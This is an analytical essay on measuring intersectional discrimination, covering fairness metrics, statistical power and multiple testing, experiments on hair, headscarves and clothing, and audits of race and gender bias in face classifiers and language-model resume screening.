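In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera (2025) simulated loan decisions with controlled discrimination to examine whether subgroup fairness criteria detect interactions or just gaps. They define four types of discrimination using the gap between men and women, the gap between Black and white applicants, and the interaction contrast.

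- Single-axis discrimination: one of the two gaps is non-zero and the contrast is zero.
- Multiple discrimination: both gaps are non-zero and the contrast is zero.
- Intersectional discrimination: both gaps are zero and the contrast is non-zero.
- Compounded discrimination: both gaps and the contrast are all non-zero.

They generated five datasets of 10,000 applicants, one for each type and one without bias. Gender and race were independent coin flips, and each applicant also had an education level, income, savings, and a loan amount and duration. Three coefficients set how strongly gender, race and the combination of being Black and a woman influenced the decision:

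| Dataset | Gender | Race | Black woman | Total for Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 3.08 |

Kanubala and Valera applied four metrics to the decisions. Demographic disparity is one minus the ratio of the lowest subgroup approval rate to the highest. "Slift" is the largest ratio between two subgroups, as in differential fairness, and "elift" compares each subgroup with the overall rate. The fourth metric is the weighted gap from subgroup fairness. The unbiased dataset scored near zero on all four. Among the other datasets, scores were lowest for single-axis discrimination, followed by intersectional, multiple and compounded discrimination. In further simulations, scores increased steadily with the strength of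 the discrimination, whether additive or purely an interaction. Kanubala and Valera concluded that the metrics do not distinguish between these two forms and respond more strongly to additive bias.

However, the "intersectional" dataset does not fit their own definition. Its coefficient applies only to Black women, but it also changes the averages for all women and all Black applicants. If a lender approves 40% of Black women and 60% of everyone else, and the four subgroups are equally large, it approves 50% of women and 60% of men, and the gap by race is also 10 percentage points. Because both gaps are non-zero, this is compounded discrimination under their definition.

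The definition is also too narrow. With equal subgroups, the race and sex gaps can both be zero only if Black women have the same rate as white men, and Black men the same rate as white women. A lender that turned away only Black women would not count as intersectional, because it would also have to turn away white men at the same rate. Kanubala and Valera cite *Parris* as a clear case of intersectional discrimination, but the pension rule in that case excluded only one of four groups, older gay employees. That lowers the average for gay employees and for older employees, so their definitions would also classify *Parris* as compounded.

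Comparing additive and interaction effects also requires discrimination of equal size in both datasets, but Black women's coefficients total 1.75 in the multiple dataset and 2.00 in the intersectional one. On those figures alone, all four metrics should be higher for the intersectional dataset, yet they were lower. The difference may come from other settings in the simulation, such as the influence of race and gender on income, or from chance, because each dataset is a single random draw. The published charts don't show which explanation is right, because they give only rescaled scores, with each metric's lowest value across the five datasets set to 0 and its highest set to 1. The lowest-scoring dataset therefore always gets a zero, so the unbiased dataset's good result shows only that it scored lowest of the five.

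Kanubala and Valera also trained a classifier on each dataset. In the multiple and compounded cases, scores were mostly higher for the classifier's predictions than for the original decisions, and they inferred that the classifier had amplified the bias. But these scores were also rescaled to a range of 0 to 1, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the underlying gap grew.

Simple arithmetic supports half of their conclusion. Compare two lenders with equal subgroups:

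| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Lender B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% | −0.30 |

Lender A's bias is additive and Lender B's involves an interaction, but both have a lowest-to-highest ratio of 0.4 and a differential fairness parameter of 0.92, so those two metrics cannot distinguish the two kinds of bias. Subgroup fairness gives the interaction the worse score, because the largest weighted gap is 0.056 for Lender B and 0.038 for Lender A. The metrics therefore do not favour additive bias in general.

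A test that doesn't distinguish the separate effects of race and sex from an effect specific to their combination is defective only if the auditor wants to know why a subgroup is behind. A Black woman has a 20% chance of approval at either lender, but Lender A needs to correct its treatment of race and of sex, while Lender B needs to find out what happens to Black women in particular.

### How many people a test needs

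A selection rate measured on a few people is uncertain, although the examples so far treat rates as exact. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*) for a group of *n* people. With 1,000 people the margin is about 3 percentage points, with 100 it is about 10, and with 20 it is about 22. If an employer selects 10 of 20 Black women over 50, its underlying rate for that group could plausibly be between 28% and 72%.

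An interaction is harder to measure than a gap because the contrast combines the random error of four rates instead of two. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For rates near 50% and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the required numbers are roughly these:

| Effect to detect | People per group or cell | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10-point gap between two groups | 392 | 784 |
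| 10-point interaction among four cells | 784 | 3,136 |
| 5-point interaction among four cells | 3,136 | 12,544 |

Detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a gap of the same size, because there are twice as many cells as there are groups in the simple comparison, and each cell must be twice as large as each group. If the interaction is half as large as the gap, detecting it takes sixteen times as many people.

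Subgroups are rarely equal in size, and the smallest adds the most error to the estimate. Even with unlimited data on the other three subgroups, detecting a 10-point interaction with 80% power requires about 196 people in the smallest one. If that subgroup makes up 1% of applicants, the auditor needs records of almost 20,000 people.

In the braids example, the 20-point gap between Black applicants with and without braids has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The interaction contrast is also 20 points, but its margin is about 33 because only ten white applicants wore braids. In a legal claim, these data would show that Black applicants with braids did worse than other Black applicants, but not that white applicants with braids avoided the same penalty.

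### Many tests and many false alarms

An auditor who tests one subgroup at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no real difference. If the employer is fair to every subgroup, testing 70 of them produces 3.5 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 97% if the tests are independent. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* gives an example with 2,592 subgroups, which would produce about 130 false alarms on average.

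The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 70 tests, the level for each subgroup is about 0.07%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole audit at 5% or less, but it makes real effects harder to find. The margin of error for a group of 20 rises from 22 points to about 38, and detecting a 10-point interaction requires about 1,790 people per cell instead of 784.

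An auditor can also reduce the number of tests by naming a few subgroups in advance, based on complaints or earlier research. This preserves statistical power for those subgroups but leaves the others untested. Searching the data for the subgroup with the worst results and then testing only that one does not help, because finding it already involved comparing all the subgroups.

### Three requirements for a fairness measure

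*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, by Johannes Himmelreich and three colleagues, proposes three requirements for any fairness measure that must work for small groups. "Minimal justice" means the standard must not be lower for some groups, particularly those with a history of discrimination, than for others. "Consistent conceptualization" means the measure must apply one idea of fairness, such as equality, throughout. "Incentive compatibility" means the measure must not reward an organisation for collecting less data or for knowingly making wrong predictions.

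Himmelreich and colleagues object that subgroup fairness fails the test of minimal justice because it weights gaps by group size. A group one-tenth the size of another can have a gap ten times as large and still pass. If the limit on the weighted gap is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population always passes, even if the software gets every decision about its members wrong and every other decision right. The objection is sound. Gaps in tiny groups are hard to estimate, but that is a reason to withhold judgement about those groups rather than to pass them because they are small.

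The paper's example for incentive compatibility has a printing error. In the example, software is right 15% of the time for a small group and 85% of the time overall. When the group makes up 1% of the data, the gap weighted by group size is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. The organisation then collects more data on the group until it makes up 20%, and the paper gives the new weighted gap as 0.014. The correct figure is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, which strengthens the argument because the measured unfairness grows twentyfold instead of doubling. The example also holds overall accuracy at 85%, although adding people for whom the software works badly would lower it to about 72%. The weighted gap would then be about 0.11, still sixteen times the original.

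This incentive exists only if the auditor takes group shares from the collected data. An auditor who uses census shares, or reweights the sample to match the population, removes the incentive. The paper's experiments fit that explanation. Adding data on a small group alone generally raised the weighted gap, while adding data on all groups in proportion left it stable or lowered it.

### The optimist's and the pessimist's test

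In place of weights, Himmelreich and colleagues suggest setting a minimum level of performance *c* for every group and using a statistical test to check it. The tests differ in who bears the burden of proof:

- The optimist presumes that the software is fair, and calls it unfair only if the upper end of some group's margin lies below *c*.
- The pessimist presumes that it is unfair, and calls it fair only if the lower end of every group's margin lies above *c*.

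Suppose the software must be right at least 70% of the time for a group (*c* = 70%) to count as fair. An optimist presumes the software is fair until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist presumes it is unfair. Both use a one-sided 5% level, with a margin of 1.64 standard errors. If the software is right for 12 of 20 people in a group, its accuracy is 60%, with a range from 42% to 78%. That range includes 70%, so the optimist cannot call the software unfair and the pessimist cannot call it fair. With 600 correct decisions out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 57% to 63%, and both reject the software. In a group of 20, the pessimist needs at least 17 correct decisions to call the software fair.

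The two tests show the uncertainty and apply the same minimum to every group. They also replace equality with sufficiency, the idea that everyone should have enough. Software that is right for 99% of white men and 75% of Black women could pass both tests at *c* = 70%. A guaranteed minimum may matter most for a medical test. It makes less sense for hiring, because no particular chance of getting a job counts as "enough", and discrimination law compares how an employer treats different people.

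The optimist's test has its own incentive problem, since an organisation that avoids collecting data on a group is less likely to fail it. The paper reports reassuring experiments on 18 datasets, in which the optimist's score tended to rise as more data became available. But the researchers measured accuracy on all members of a group, including those whose records were used to train the software. As more of the group entered the training data, the software was tested on more of the same people it was trained on, which alone would raise its accuracy.

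The margin formula also fails in the smallest groups. If the software is right for both members of a group of two, the estimated error is zero, so the lower limit on accuracy is 100%, with no uncertainty. For one subgroup of a single person, the paper reports an impossible lower limit of −11%. The paper presents the two tests as illustrations and leaves the correction for many overlapping subgroups to later work.

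### Pooling information across subgroups

Data on related groups can improve estimates for small ones. For example, outcomes for women in general and for Black applicants in general give some indication of outcomes for Black women. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) builds this idea into a statistical model. In the US census data it uses, the smallest group has 9,216 people when the data are divided by gender, 963 when nationality is added, and 5 when race is added too.

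A hierarchical model can first predict each subgroup's rate from the separate effects of its attributes, then move that estimate toward the subgroup's observed rate, moving it further when there is more data. Suppose the separate effects predict a selection rate of 40%, but the employer selected 20% of the subgroup. If subgroups' underlying rates typically differ from their predictions by about 10 points, the model's estimate is about 31% for a subgroup of 20 people and about 21% for one of 500.

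To test the approach, Foulds and colleagues estimated the differential fairness parameter from 1% of the census data and compared the result with a consensus estimate from all the data. Estimates from raw counts were off by 2.1 on average. Smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count, reduced the error to 0.74, and the hierarchical model reduced it to 0.34. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, the error fell less, from 0.54 to 0.39. A simpler Bayesian model with no interactions had the lowest error there, 0.21.

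Pooling suits an auditor who wants good estimates on average, but it makes intersectional claims harder to prove. It pulls the estimates for small subgroups towards the additive prediction, which shrinks the departure from that prediction that the claimant has to show. In the example with 20 people, a 20-point shortfall becomes 9 points. Pooling also does not automatically prevent false alarms. When Rahul and colleagues tested a multilevel method from epidemiology that works on the same principle, it wrongly flagged at least one subgroup in 29 of 30 datasets of rounded answers.

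### Bounds that hold for all subgroups at once

The Bonferroni correction is wasteful when subgroups overlap, because tests on "Black women" and "Black women under 25" partly repeat each other. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, take the overlap into account with the bootstrap, a method that imitates repeated sampling:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original records, allowing the same record to appear more than once.
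2. For each subgroup, calculate how far its gap in the new dataset differs from its gap in the original, adjusted for the size of the group.
3. Record the largest of these differences.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and use the value that 95% of the recorded maxima stay below to set the margins.

The procedure is based on the largest error in any subgroup, so the probability that all the bounds are correct at once is about 95%. An auditor can therefore look through the subgroups, pick the worst and still rely on its bound.

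The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time did so in 84% of trials with 100 records and 88% of trials with 1,600. The method also confirmed only 15% of the groups that actually met a given standard when it had 100 records, compared with 74% when it had 1,600.

For finding possible discrimination, Cherian and Candès offer a less strict guarantee. They limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. At a limit of 10%, an audit that flags 20 subgroups should include about two false alarms at most, on average. Using COMPAS risk scores for 6,781 people, they searched 58 subgroups defined by race, sex and age for those in which the software wrongly labelled people high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average. The method flagged nearly every subgroup under 25, regardless of race, and among Black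 defendants it mainly flagged younger people.

That last result suggests that age alone may account for much of the pattern. The method compares each subgroup with the overall rate, so it finds disadvantaged subgroups but doesn't test whether the disadvantage is additive. An auditor could apply the same resampling to the interaction contrast, but would need larger samples.

### Tests that adapt to group size

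The plain bootstrap fails in very small groups. If both members of a group of two got the same decision, every resampled dataset repeats that result, so the estimated uncertainty is almost zero. Cherian and Candès avoid this by using the variation in the whole sample to set the margins of small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) switches between two tests. It uses the standard large-sample test if at least 30 people inside the group and 30 outside it got each decision. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible and then updates their plausibility with the observed counts.

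The standard and Bayesian methods can give very different results. For a census subgroup of two girls under 18, the standard method estimated the gap from everyone else at between −20 and −19 points, which is too narrow a range to infer from two people. The Bayesian range was −19 to +49 points. For a group of 1,522 people, the two ranges were almost identical.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how extreme the results in a small group must be before their test can detect a disadvantage. If an employer rejects half of all applicants, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of ten only if at least nine are rejected. If the employer rejects 90% of all applicants, the group must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected. Employers reject far more than half of the applicants for many desirable jobs, so they could turn away every member of a small subgroup without failing the test.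 A result of "no significant disparity" in such a group is therefore no evidence either way about whether the employer is fair.

The 5% significance level is itself a threshold, although Ferrara and colleagues present the method as a replacement for arbitrary thresholds. They test each subgroup separately, so false alarms across many subgroups remain a problem. In very large groups, the test can also detect differences too small to matter, so an auditor still has to decide how large a gap is worth acting on. For example, with 500,000 people in each of two groups, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant.

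When a group such as white applicants with braids is missing from the data, no method of analysis can supply it, but an experimenter can by sending employers invented applications or showing people photographs in which race and hairstyle vary independently. With 784 applications for each of the four combinations of race and hairstyle, the experiment could detect a 10-percentage-point interaction that an analysis of the employer's own records would almost certainly miss.

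## Experiments on how people judge hair and dress by race and gender

In a crossed design, the researcher includes every combination of two traits and decides at random who sees which one. Two hair types and two races give the four groups needed to calculate the interaction contrast. The researcher can also give all applicants otherwise identical files, so that a difference in experience cannot explain why those with braids are judged differently.

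### Natural hair in recruitment

*The Natural Hair Bias in Job Recruitment* (Koval and Rosette, 2020) reports four studies of how people acting as recruiters judge women's hair. In the first, 480 participants looked at mock social media profiles of Black women with natural hair (such as afros, braids or twists), Black women with straightened hair, and white women with curly or straight hair. They rated the Black applicants with natural hair lowest for professionalism and competence, and recommended them least often for interviews.

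*Black women with natural hair face biases from potential employers* (Reynolds, 2020) reports that participants also rated curly-haired white women as less professional than straight-haired white women, so part of the penalty may apply to curly hair regardless of race. Separate penalties for race and for unstraightened hair would be enough to put Black women with natural hair last, so their ranking does not by itself prove an interaction. An interaction would require natural hair to lower Black women's ratings more than curly hair lowers white women's.

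The study also compares two kinds of unstraightened hair, because the white women had curls rather than afros or twists. Testing the braids penalty would require showing the same braids on a white woman, but participants might then react to how unusual she looked.

Profiles of different women can differ in more than hair, so another experiment used one woman. *Research Suggests Bias Against Natural Hair Limits Job Opportunities for Black Women*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that one group of participants saw a Black woman with natural hair and a second group saw her with straight hair. The second group thought her more polished, refined and respectable, and recommended her more strongly for an interview. This is better evidence that her hair caused the difference, though the comparison did not vary race.

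Koval and Rosette then varied the job. One of the studies on industries recruited MBA students, according to CNN (2020), and the paper's other three studies recruited from the general population. For a post in consulting, participants again rated Black women with natural hair as less professional and less competent than Black women with straightened hair. For a post in advertising, hair made no difference to ratings of professionalism or to interview recommendations. The researchers suggest that advertising is a more creative industry with looser dress norms. If so, the penalty depends on what people think a job requires, and it would look smaller in the combined figures of a recruitment agency that served both industries.

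These participants never met the applicant, and because they weren't hiring anyone, they risked neither a lawsuit nor the loss of a good employee. The profiles are fairly realistic, since Koval told MSUToday that many recruiters admit to looking applicants up online.

The conference poster *By a Hair's Difference* (Cielto, Wauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured behaviour instead of opinions. In video chats, 1,100 white men with an average age of about 26 gave a Black woman more of their time when her hair was straight than when it was natural. Her race was the same in both conditions, so the result doesn't show whether the men would also give a white woman less time if her hair were curly.

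*The Effect of Natural Hair on Stereotype Activation* tested directly for the interaction between race and hair and did not detect it. In two studies, participants saw a photograph of a person and then responded to positive and negative adjectives. If natural hair on a Black woman brings a negative stereotype to mind, it should change how fast participants respond to negative words compared with positive ones. The predicted interaction of race, hairstyle and type of word was not statistically significant. The second study varied facial expression instead of race. Expression affected response times, so the method could detect some effects of a photograph, but hair did not detectably alter the effect of expression. These results count only weakly against Koval and Rosette, because a three-way interaction is hard to detect and people may still judge hair harshly when they have time to think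 about professionalism.

### A headscarf on German job applications

In a field experiment, employers make real decisions without knowing they are being studied. For *Discrimination against Female Migrants Wearing Headscarves*, Weichselbaumer (2016) sent 1,474 applications for office jobs in seven German cities. German job seekers normally attach a photograph, so she could show a headscarf without arousing suspicion.

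The applicant was Sandra Bauer, Meryem Öztürk, or Meryem Öztürk in a headscarf. The same model posed for every photograph, and the files were otherwise the same. Each applicant was 27 and single, had all her schooling and training in Germany, and had four years' experience. Weichselbaumer sent each employer only one application, because an employer who noticed two similar files might suspect a test and behave better than usual. She counted an invitation to interview or an expression of interest as a callback:

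| | All jobs | Secretary | Accountant | Chief accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German name, no headscarf | 18.8% | 12.8% | 29% | 27.3% |
| Turkish name, no headscarf | 13.5% | 9.6% | 19% | 19% |
| Turkish name, headscarf | 4.2% | 3.7% | 5.8% | 3.6% |

With the headscarf, Öztürk had to send about 4.5 times as many applications as Bauer to get the same number of callbacks. For chief accountant jobs it was 7.6 times as many, but that figure is based on only three callbacks from 83 applications. The estimate of the headscarf penalty across all jobs is much more reliable, at 9.3 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.5.

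Weichselbaumer included no applicant with both a German name and a headscarf, because few women in Germany fit that description. This is reasonable for measuring discrimination against women of Turkish origin, but the results can't show whether employers penalise the headscarf equally on all women or more on Turkish women.

If Sandra Bauer had also applied in a headscarf and her callback rate had fallen by the same 9.3 points, to 9.5%, the effects of the name and the headscarf would simply add. If her rate had stayed at 18.8%, the headscarf would have reduced callbacks only in combination with the name Öztürk. In proportional terms, however, the headscarf cut Öztürk's callbacks by 69%, and the same cut would leave Bauer with 5.8%. For any result between 5.8% and 9.5%, an analyst who used differences and one who used ratios would disagree about whether the combination led to more or fewer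 callbacks than expected. *Multiple Discrimination against Female Immigrants Wearing Headscarves*, the journal version of the study, draws on theories of intersectionality, but the callback rates fit a purely additive account as well.

Weichselbaumer also looked for employers' reasons and found no larger headscarf penalty for job advertisements that mentioned contact with a team or customers, or for those that asked for a neat appearance. This does not support the idea that employers mainly want to appear neutral to customers, an aim that the EU's Court of Justice has accepted as a defence of headscarf bans. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points.

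About a third of the applications included a good but not excellent reference letter about the applicant's work and character. The letter narrowed the gap between the applicants, mostly by lowering Bauer's callback rate by about 7 percentage points. Weichselbaumer explains that employers assumed the best about a German-named applicant until they read a merely good reference.

Employers may have objected to any head covering in an application photograph, not to the headscarf in particular. Weichselbaumer argues that the wearer loses the job either way. The harm is the same, but the cause matters for deciding what to fix, and a photograph of an applicant in an ordinary hat would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

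Most of the earlier experiments she reviews had similar results. Unkelbach and colleagues asked German students to reject half of a large pool of applicants, and the students rejected women in headscarves more often. In a study by Ghumman and Ryan, women asked about work at shops in two American malls, wearing a headscarf on half of the 112 visits. They got significantly fewer callbacks when they wore it. In a similar study by King and Ahmad, with 81 encounters, the callback rate was 24% with Muslim dress and 35% without. That difference is not significant in so small a sample, but conversations with managers were shorter when the women wore Muslim dress.

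The clearest exception is a web experiment by Ghumman and Jackson in the American Midwest. Students rated men in Muslim turbans as the least employable of all the applicants and women in headscarves as the most employable. The contrast may reflect gender, but the garments also differed, so the experiment has the same kind of gap as the German study. Students may also be more liberal than personnel managers, as Weichselbaumer notes.

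### The same sweatshirt on Black and white men

Men of any race can wear a sweatshirt without looking odd, so an experiment can show men of each race both with and without one. Kahn and Davies (2017) did this in *What Influences Shooter Bias?*, partly in response to the argument over the hooded sweatshirt that Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager, was wearing when a neighbourhood watch coordinator killed him in 2012.

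They showed 56 students photographs of three Black men and three white men. Each man appeared in a baggy grey sweatshirt, headband and sideways cap, and also in a shirt and tie. He held a gun, a phone or a wallet. The students had 0.63 seconds to press one key to "shoot" an armed man or another to spare an unarmed one. These are their average error rates:

| | Black, sweatshirt | Black, shirt and tie | White, sweatshirt | White, shirt and tie |
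|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot an unarmed man | 13.5% | 11.2% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Spared an armed man | 15.4% | 18.9% | 18.8% | 20.2% |

When the men wore the sweatshirt, students shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men and spared armed Black men less often than armed white men. When the men wore a shirt and tie, the racial differences were not statistically significant. The interaction of race, clothing and object has a p-value of 0.04, so chance alone would produce an interaction at least this large about 4% of the time.

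This is the most direct evidence that people interpret the same garment differently depending on the wearer's race, but it is weak. Each student saw about 18 photographs of each kind, so the 2.5-point gap between unarmed Black and white men in sweatshirts is roughly one extra mistake for every two students. Neither that gap (p = 0.09) nor the gap between unarmed Black men in the two outfits (p = 0.10) is statistically significant by itself.

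In a summary for SPSP, a society of psychologists, Kahn wrote that clothing had "no effect" on decisions to shoot white men. The results for white men did change, though not significantly. Among unarmed men, changing from a shirt and tie to the sweatshirt raised the error rate by 2.3 points for Black men and lowered it by 1.8 points for white men. Almost half of the 4.1-point interaction comes from the change for white men, which Kahn treats as zero. With only six men in the photographs, one unusual face could have influenced the result.

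In a companion experiment that supports the general idea, Kahn and Davies flashed the name of a Los Angeles neighbourhood before each photograph, too briefly for students to read consciously. Racial bias was stronger after "South Central" than after "Beverly Hills", again with a p-value of 0.04. No police officers took part in either experiment. Kahn and Davies note that in several earlier studies officers were quicker to react to armed Black men, but made fewer racially biased errors than other participants.

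Alinor and Tinkler (2021), in *Take Off Your Hoodie*, got a contrary result in three studies using a version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily people pair two categories, in this case Black or white men with weapons. Participants associated Black men with threat more strongly than they did white men, whatever the men wore. They also associated professional dress with threat more strongly than casual dress, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

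One method measures associations, which need not lead to the decisions that the other measures. The clothes also differ, since Kahn and Davies chose a sideways cap and headband to look threatening, while the other experiments used ordinary casual clothes. Even so, racial bias appears in both sets of experiments but the effect of clothing changes with the task, so it is risky to assume that a suit protects Black men.

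### Clothing that changes the race people see

All these experiments assume that clothes don't affect which race a participant perceives. Freeman, Penner and colleagues tested that assumption in *Looking the Part* (2011). They used software to morph 16 computer-generated faces from white to Black in 13 steps, and put each face above either business clothes or a janitor's uniform. Participants were asked to classify every face as white or Black as quickly and accurately as possible.

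In the first experiment, 34 students answered by pressing a key. The uniform raised the odds of the answer "Black" by about 20% compared with business clothes. In the second, 21 students answered with a computer mouse, and the uniform raised the odds by about 30%. For a face that people would otherwise call Black half the time, that is a shift of roughly 5 percentage points. One step along the 13-step scale of facial features changed the log-odds about six times as much as the clothes did.

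Clothing had a larger effect when faces were more ambiguous, although the evidence for this was borderline in the second experiment. The students' mouse movements also showed hesitation. The cursor tended to bend towards "Black" on the way when they classified a face in a janitor's uniform as white, and towards "white" when they classified a face in business clothes as Black.

Freeman and colleagues explain this through stereotypes. A uniform suggests low status, people associate low status with being Black, and this association influences their judgement when the face is ambiguous. The researchers built a small simulated neural network on this basis, and its output matched the students' answers almost perfectly. This shows that the explanation could work, but they had set the strengths of the connections partly from earlier results, including a slightly stronger link between "Black" and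 "low status". They also acknowledge that the stereotype might concern pay, intelligence or "dirty work" rather than status.

The samples were small and mostly white, and participants could answer only "white" or "Black". Those who would have said "mixed" or "not sure" had to choose one, so clothing may have influenced their answers more than it would outside the laboratory.

Still, even a small effect of this kind complicates the crossed design, because the race that a researcher assigns to a photograph may not be the race that a participant sees. For example, a recruiter might select 60% of the applicants he sees as white and 40% of those he sees as Black, with clothes affecting his decisions only by changing which race he sees. If he sees a racially ambiguous applicant as Black 60% of the time in a suit and 65% of the time in a uniform, the applicant's chance of selection is 48% in the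 suit and 47% in the uniform.

A researcher who compared the two outfits would report a one-point penalty for the uniform, although the penalty comes entirely from the recruiter's racial bias. If she compared only the cases in which the recruiter saw the applicant as Black, she would find 40% for both outfits and conclude that clothing had no effect. Both calculations are correct, but neither isolates an effect of dress separate from race. An auditor who has no record of applicants' race and asks people to label it from photographs faces the same difficulty, because some applicants would be labeled differently if they changed clothes.

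## Experiments on AI models

Researchers can give an AI model the same job application thousands of times, changing only the applicant's name, so crossed experiments on software can be far larger than those on students or employers. The best-known early test of software on combinations of traits, however, used photographs of real people.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They first needed suitable photographs. In Adience, a standard set for this task, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, and in IJB-A, a US government set, 79.6% did. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of Adience and 4.4% of IJB-A. (A caption in the paper assigns the 4.4% to Adience, which doesn't fit the paper's own totals.)

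Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women hold a large share of the seats. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and the researchers grouped the three lighter types together and the three darker types together. Each of the four combinations of skin group and gender made up between 21% and 30% of the dataset.

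The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

The mix of people in the photographs affects the overall error rate. If a program mislabelled 34.7% of darker-skinned women and nobody else, its error rate would be 7.4% on the parliamentarians, 2.6% on Adience and 1.5% on IJB-A, where a buyer could easily think it was reliable.

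These results did not establish that skin colour caused the errors. About 97% of the darker-skinned politicians sat in African parliaments, so skin type was correlated with other differences between the faces or the photographs. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020) describes a test of this by Muthukumar, who digitally changed only the skin tone in the same portraits. An open-source classifier's answers hardly changed.

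Krishnan and colleagues trained five neural networks on photographs of seven racial groups, with nearly equal numbers of Black men (6,096) and Black women (6,137), and tested them on about 11,000 other photographs. Most of the networks were right about 91% of the time overall, but all five did worst on Black women, with an average accuracy of 74.9%. Two of them classified women more accurately than men in every racial group except Black people, where they were 3.7 percentage points less accurate on women. Because the gap changes direction, race and gender interact on any scale of measurement. Nearly equal numbers in the training set were not enough to remove this reversal, and the researchers suspect that differences in facial structure play a part.

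### Résumés that differ only in the name

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text and can process résumés. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested a type called an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so an employer could use the model to find the résumés closest to a job description.

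They tested three such models, all built on the open model Mistral-7B, with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. Copies of a résumé differed only in the first name. The surname was always Williams, which about as many Black as white Americans have. The simulated employer picked the 10% of résumés closest to each job description, and Wilson and Caliskan checked whether it picked one group significantly more often than another. Three models and nine occupations give 27 tests for each pair of groups:

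| Groups compared | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White women and white men | 7 | 5 | 15 |

Black men did worst, but the 27–0 result for men may partly reflect differences in how common the names were. To mirror the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. When they grouped applicants by race alone, white names came out ahead in about 85% of tests. When they repeated this comparison with white names that were only as common as the Black ones, Black names came out ahead in 14 of 27 tests and white names in 6. The comparison of Black women with Black men doesn't have this problem, because their names were about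 equally common.

An audit by gender alone would have been misleading. Men's names came out ahead in 14 of its tests and women's in 3, although within each race women's names came out ahead more often than men's. This can happen because the audit takes the top tenth of a single ranking of all four groups, and the gender gap near the top of that ranking can differ from the gap within each race.

Another team asked chatbots for a score. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, first studied OpenAI's GPT alone. Their published version of 2025 covers two GPT models (3.5 Turbo and 4o) and one each from three other developers: Llama 3-70b, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned qualifications and instructed the models to score them from 0 to 100. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools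 exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), an article by the researchers, gives the following averages for GPT-3.5 Turbo, relative to white men with the same qualifications:

| | White | Black | Effect of a Black name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | −0.303 | −0.303 |
| Women | +0.223 | +0.379 | +0.156 |

A Black name lowers a man's score and raises a woman's, so race and gender interact on any scale. The difference between these two effects, called the interaction contrast, is 0.46 points. If the four race-gender groups are the same size, Black applicants score on average only 0.07 points below white applicants, so an audit by race alone would show about a quarter of the penalty that Black men receive.

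These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points (about 35% of applicants), a Black woman's chance of advancing would be 1.7 percentage points higher than a white man's, a white woman's 1.4 points higher and a Black man's 1.4 points lower. The impact ratio for Black men would still be above 0.9, so the software would pass the four-fifths rule. The article is inconsistent about how many of the five models penalize Black men, reporting most of them in one place and all of them in another.

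### Realistic prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested eight models on real résumés from information technology workers, changing names and pronouns to signal race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, four open models recommended Black and white candidates for interview at rates within 2 percentage points of each other.

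The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as a description of the company from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This produced gaps of up to 12 points, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. A description of Meta raised the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11. The same description produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the models answered only yes or no. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap, and adding the top-10% rule brought it back. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

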